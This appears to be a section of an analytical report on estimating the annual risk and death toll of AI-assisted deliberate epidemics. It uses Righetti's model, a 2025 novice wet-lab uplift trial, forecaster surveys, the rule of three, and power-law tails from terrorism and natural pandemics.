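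In a second AI scenario, AI also helps to discover more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but average deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. The median total increases from 14,000 deaths a year to about 52,000, mostly because the epidemics are larger.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates of the annual chance were a little lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% in the baseline and 0.6% in the first AI scenario. They had read a draft of his reasoning, so their agreement is weak evidence that he is right. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The group's range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

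### How many people would try

Willingness has the least evidence of any factor. Righetti compares bioterrorists with people who commit other kinds of violence and people with extreme beliefs, and also uses the few recorded cases involving biological agents. The resulting rates range from 0.00002 attempts per million people a year to as many as 100 per million in survey answers about biology PhDs. He suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question.

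With Righetti's central values, multiplying each group's size by its rate gives about 2.6 people a year who make a serious attempt. A database he cites lists only 13 cases of people pursuing any biological agent from 1993 to 2024, or about one every two and a half years. He thinks many attempts never become public, and some experts told him that the true number of people who intend to use ricin, a plant poison, is more than 30 times the official count.

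AI companies can see some activity that public records miss. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Such counts measure requests rather than attempts, and each company sees only its own users. Still, analysts could track these counts from year to year, which they cannot do with epidemics that have never happened.

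### What a real trial changed

In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial similar to the one in Righetti's scenario. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, including three it considered the most important. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models available that summer. About five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three of those tasks, compared with about four in the group with language models (5.2%).

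Allowing for chance, the language models could have done anything from lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. The result does not support the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario, although the tasks were different and he assumed three months of work. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also estimates that participants with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

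Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. An analyst who converted that ratio into laboratory success would have greatly overestimated the uplift in the 2025 trial. But AI models have improved a lot since that trial, so it doesn't show how much current models would help.

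Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the study's results came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group to succeed. Superforecasters came closest to the results, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%.

The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

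Their estimates varied much less across possible trial results than the novices' success rates did. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of the others, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate for an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. At a 50% success rate, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 survey found for a similar scenario. The range of answers narrowed after respondents saw the results and each other's forecasts, but nobody can check whether the narrower range contains the true probability.

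### What fifty years without an attack can rule out

Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as an exception to the shortage of data for testing misuse models, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. The usual way to calculate this limit is the **rule of three**. If an event has the same probability p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

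p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no deliberate epidemic in the 50 years from 1970 to 2019, the upper limit is 3/50, or 6% a year. If the true probability were higher, at least one epidemic would have been more than 95% likely.

This limit is 40 times Righetti's baseline estimate, and bringing it down to 0.3% would take 1,000 years without an event. The record therefore cannot settle any of the main disagreements between forecasters, but it can rule out extreme answers. For example, if 100 in every million biology PhDs tried each year, Righetti's other central values would imply an epidemic about every two and a half years.

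The calculation also assumes that the past 50 years resemble the future. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". In 1970, no individual could have made a virus from its genetic sequence, so the early years say little about the risk today. If AI changes the risk again, the count starts over. Three years without an attack under the new conditions would give an upper limit of 63%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 100% here, because it works only when n is large.)

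The limit also depends on what counts as an event. Parry and colleagues include accidental releases in their question, and some experts Righetti interviewed think the 1977 influenza pandemic should affect the estimate because it may have started with a laboratory leak. One such event in 50 years would suggest a rate of 2% a year, almost seven times the median forecast.

### Borrowing the tail of terrorism

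Deaths from terrorism of all kinds provide much more data. Aaron Clauset and colleagues found in 2007 that deaths per attack follow a power law, with a tail index of about 1.4. In 2013, Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 as deadly as September 11. Such an attack was unlikely in any given year but not far outside the historical pattern.

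The estimate implies a 0.3–1.1% chance a year of an attack with about 3,000 deaths. Extending this curve at α = 1.4 makes an attack with 100,000 deaths about 135 times rarer, with a chance of between one in 47,000 and one in 13,000 a year. The median expert's estimate for a human-caused epidemic of that size is 40 to 140 times higher.

The gap may arise partly because most attacks in the terrorism data involved bombs and guns, which kill people in one place over a short time. An epidemic can keep growing after the attacker has finished, as a computer worm does, so the distribution of deaths from epidemics could have a much heavier tail. The survey question also covers accidents and attacks by states, which the terrorism data leave out.

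Whether future attackers would resemble past ones is harder to judge. People who expect them to can point to how few terrorists have pursued biological weapons, and to evidence Righetti cites that COVID-19 did not noticeably increase ISIS's and al-Qaeda's interest in them. In the survey he uses, respondents thought that only about 5% of people who wanted to start an epidemic would keep working on it for a year.

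Past attackers may have chosen bombs because biological weapons were too difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make biological agents before turning to sarin, a nerve gas. If difficulty was the main obstacle, past choices would understate the risk once AI made the work easier. Motives also change in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so even a reliable average over 50 years could be wrong for the next five.

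### Borrowing the tail of natural epidemics

Natural epidemics are better evidence of how many people a disease can kill once it spreads. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 72 epidemics since antiquity and found a tail so heavy that the mean would be infinite if the world's population did not limit the death toll. Their list contains only epidemics that became large enough for historians to record, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a deliberate release would spread at all.

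Deliberate epidemics could also differ in size from natural ones. Attackers might choose a virus that is easy to make rather than the deadliest one, but they would be trying to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Righetti uses natural pandemics as a proxy for severity, but notes that forecasters thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths much less likely than one would expect from history.

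Even for a recent pandemic, the death toll depends on which deaths analysts count and over what period. One of the historical datasets lists 2.5 million recorded COVID-19 deaths over the first 72 weeks, while Righetti estimates 20 million excess deaths over three years. Experts also find it hard to predict an epidemic that has already begun. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes a study in which both experts and laypeople underestimated the first-year effect of COVID-19 on the UK, although the experts did better.

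### Why a few outcomes decide the expected deaths

Most of the estimates that Righetti compares put the average epidemic at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Those largest epidemics, which may happen less than once in a century, therefore account for more than half of the average.

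Suppose epidemic deaths follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, from 10,000 deaths up to a cap of 100 million. The median epidemic kills about 40,000 people, but the average is 1 million. About 2% of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, and these account for 69% of expected deaths. If the cap is raised to the world's population, about 8 billion, the average rises to 9 million, while the median hardly changes.

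Forecasts have the same problem. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by 2030. Spread over the roughly eight remaining years, that is about 0.15% a year, which adds at least 120,000 expected deaths a year. The 0.3% from the 2025 survey adds only 300 a year if every epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people.

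The two medians also fit together badly, because they imply that an epidemic with 80 million deaths is half as likely as one with 100,000, which gives a tail index of about 0.1. Different people answered the two surveys, so perhaps no single expert believes this. But an analyst who combined the medians into one curve would still get an enormous average death toll.

### Which cyber methods carry over

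Logarithmic questions are even more useful here than for ransomware, because the probabilities are so small that, like quantities, they can differ by orders of magnitude. Annual probabilities of 0.005% and 1% look almost identical on a scale from 0% to 100%, but they mean one outbreak every 20,000 years and one every 100 years.

**Exceedance probabilities** also carry over. Analysts should ask the same panel about several death tolls to expose contradictions like the one above. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers two sizes of harm, though not for biology alone. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The estimate for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

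Estimating the number of epidemics separately from their size also works. Righetti's two AI scenarios show why this matters, since one mainly makes epidemics more frequent and the other mainly makes them larger. Analysts can also test forecasters by asking them to predict trial results. The 15 respondents who were most accurate on Active Site's results and similar questions gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But predicting how novices perform in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting epidemics, so this accuracy is a weak reason to give their forecasts more weight.

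The actuarial method of fitting a tail to claims above a threshold does not work for biological misuse. Hill's formula needs several events in the tail, and with a threshold low enough to leave any data, the estimate would describe poisoned letters rather than epidemics. The method works for natural epidemics, which include dozens of large events, but the estimate applies to deliberate epidemics only if their tail is similar.

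Waiting for more data will not help either. The earlier rule requires nine expected events to detect a doubling, which would take 3,000 years at a yearly rate of 0.3%.
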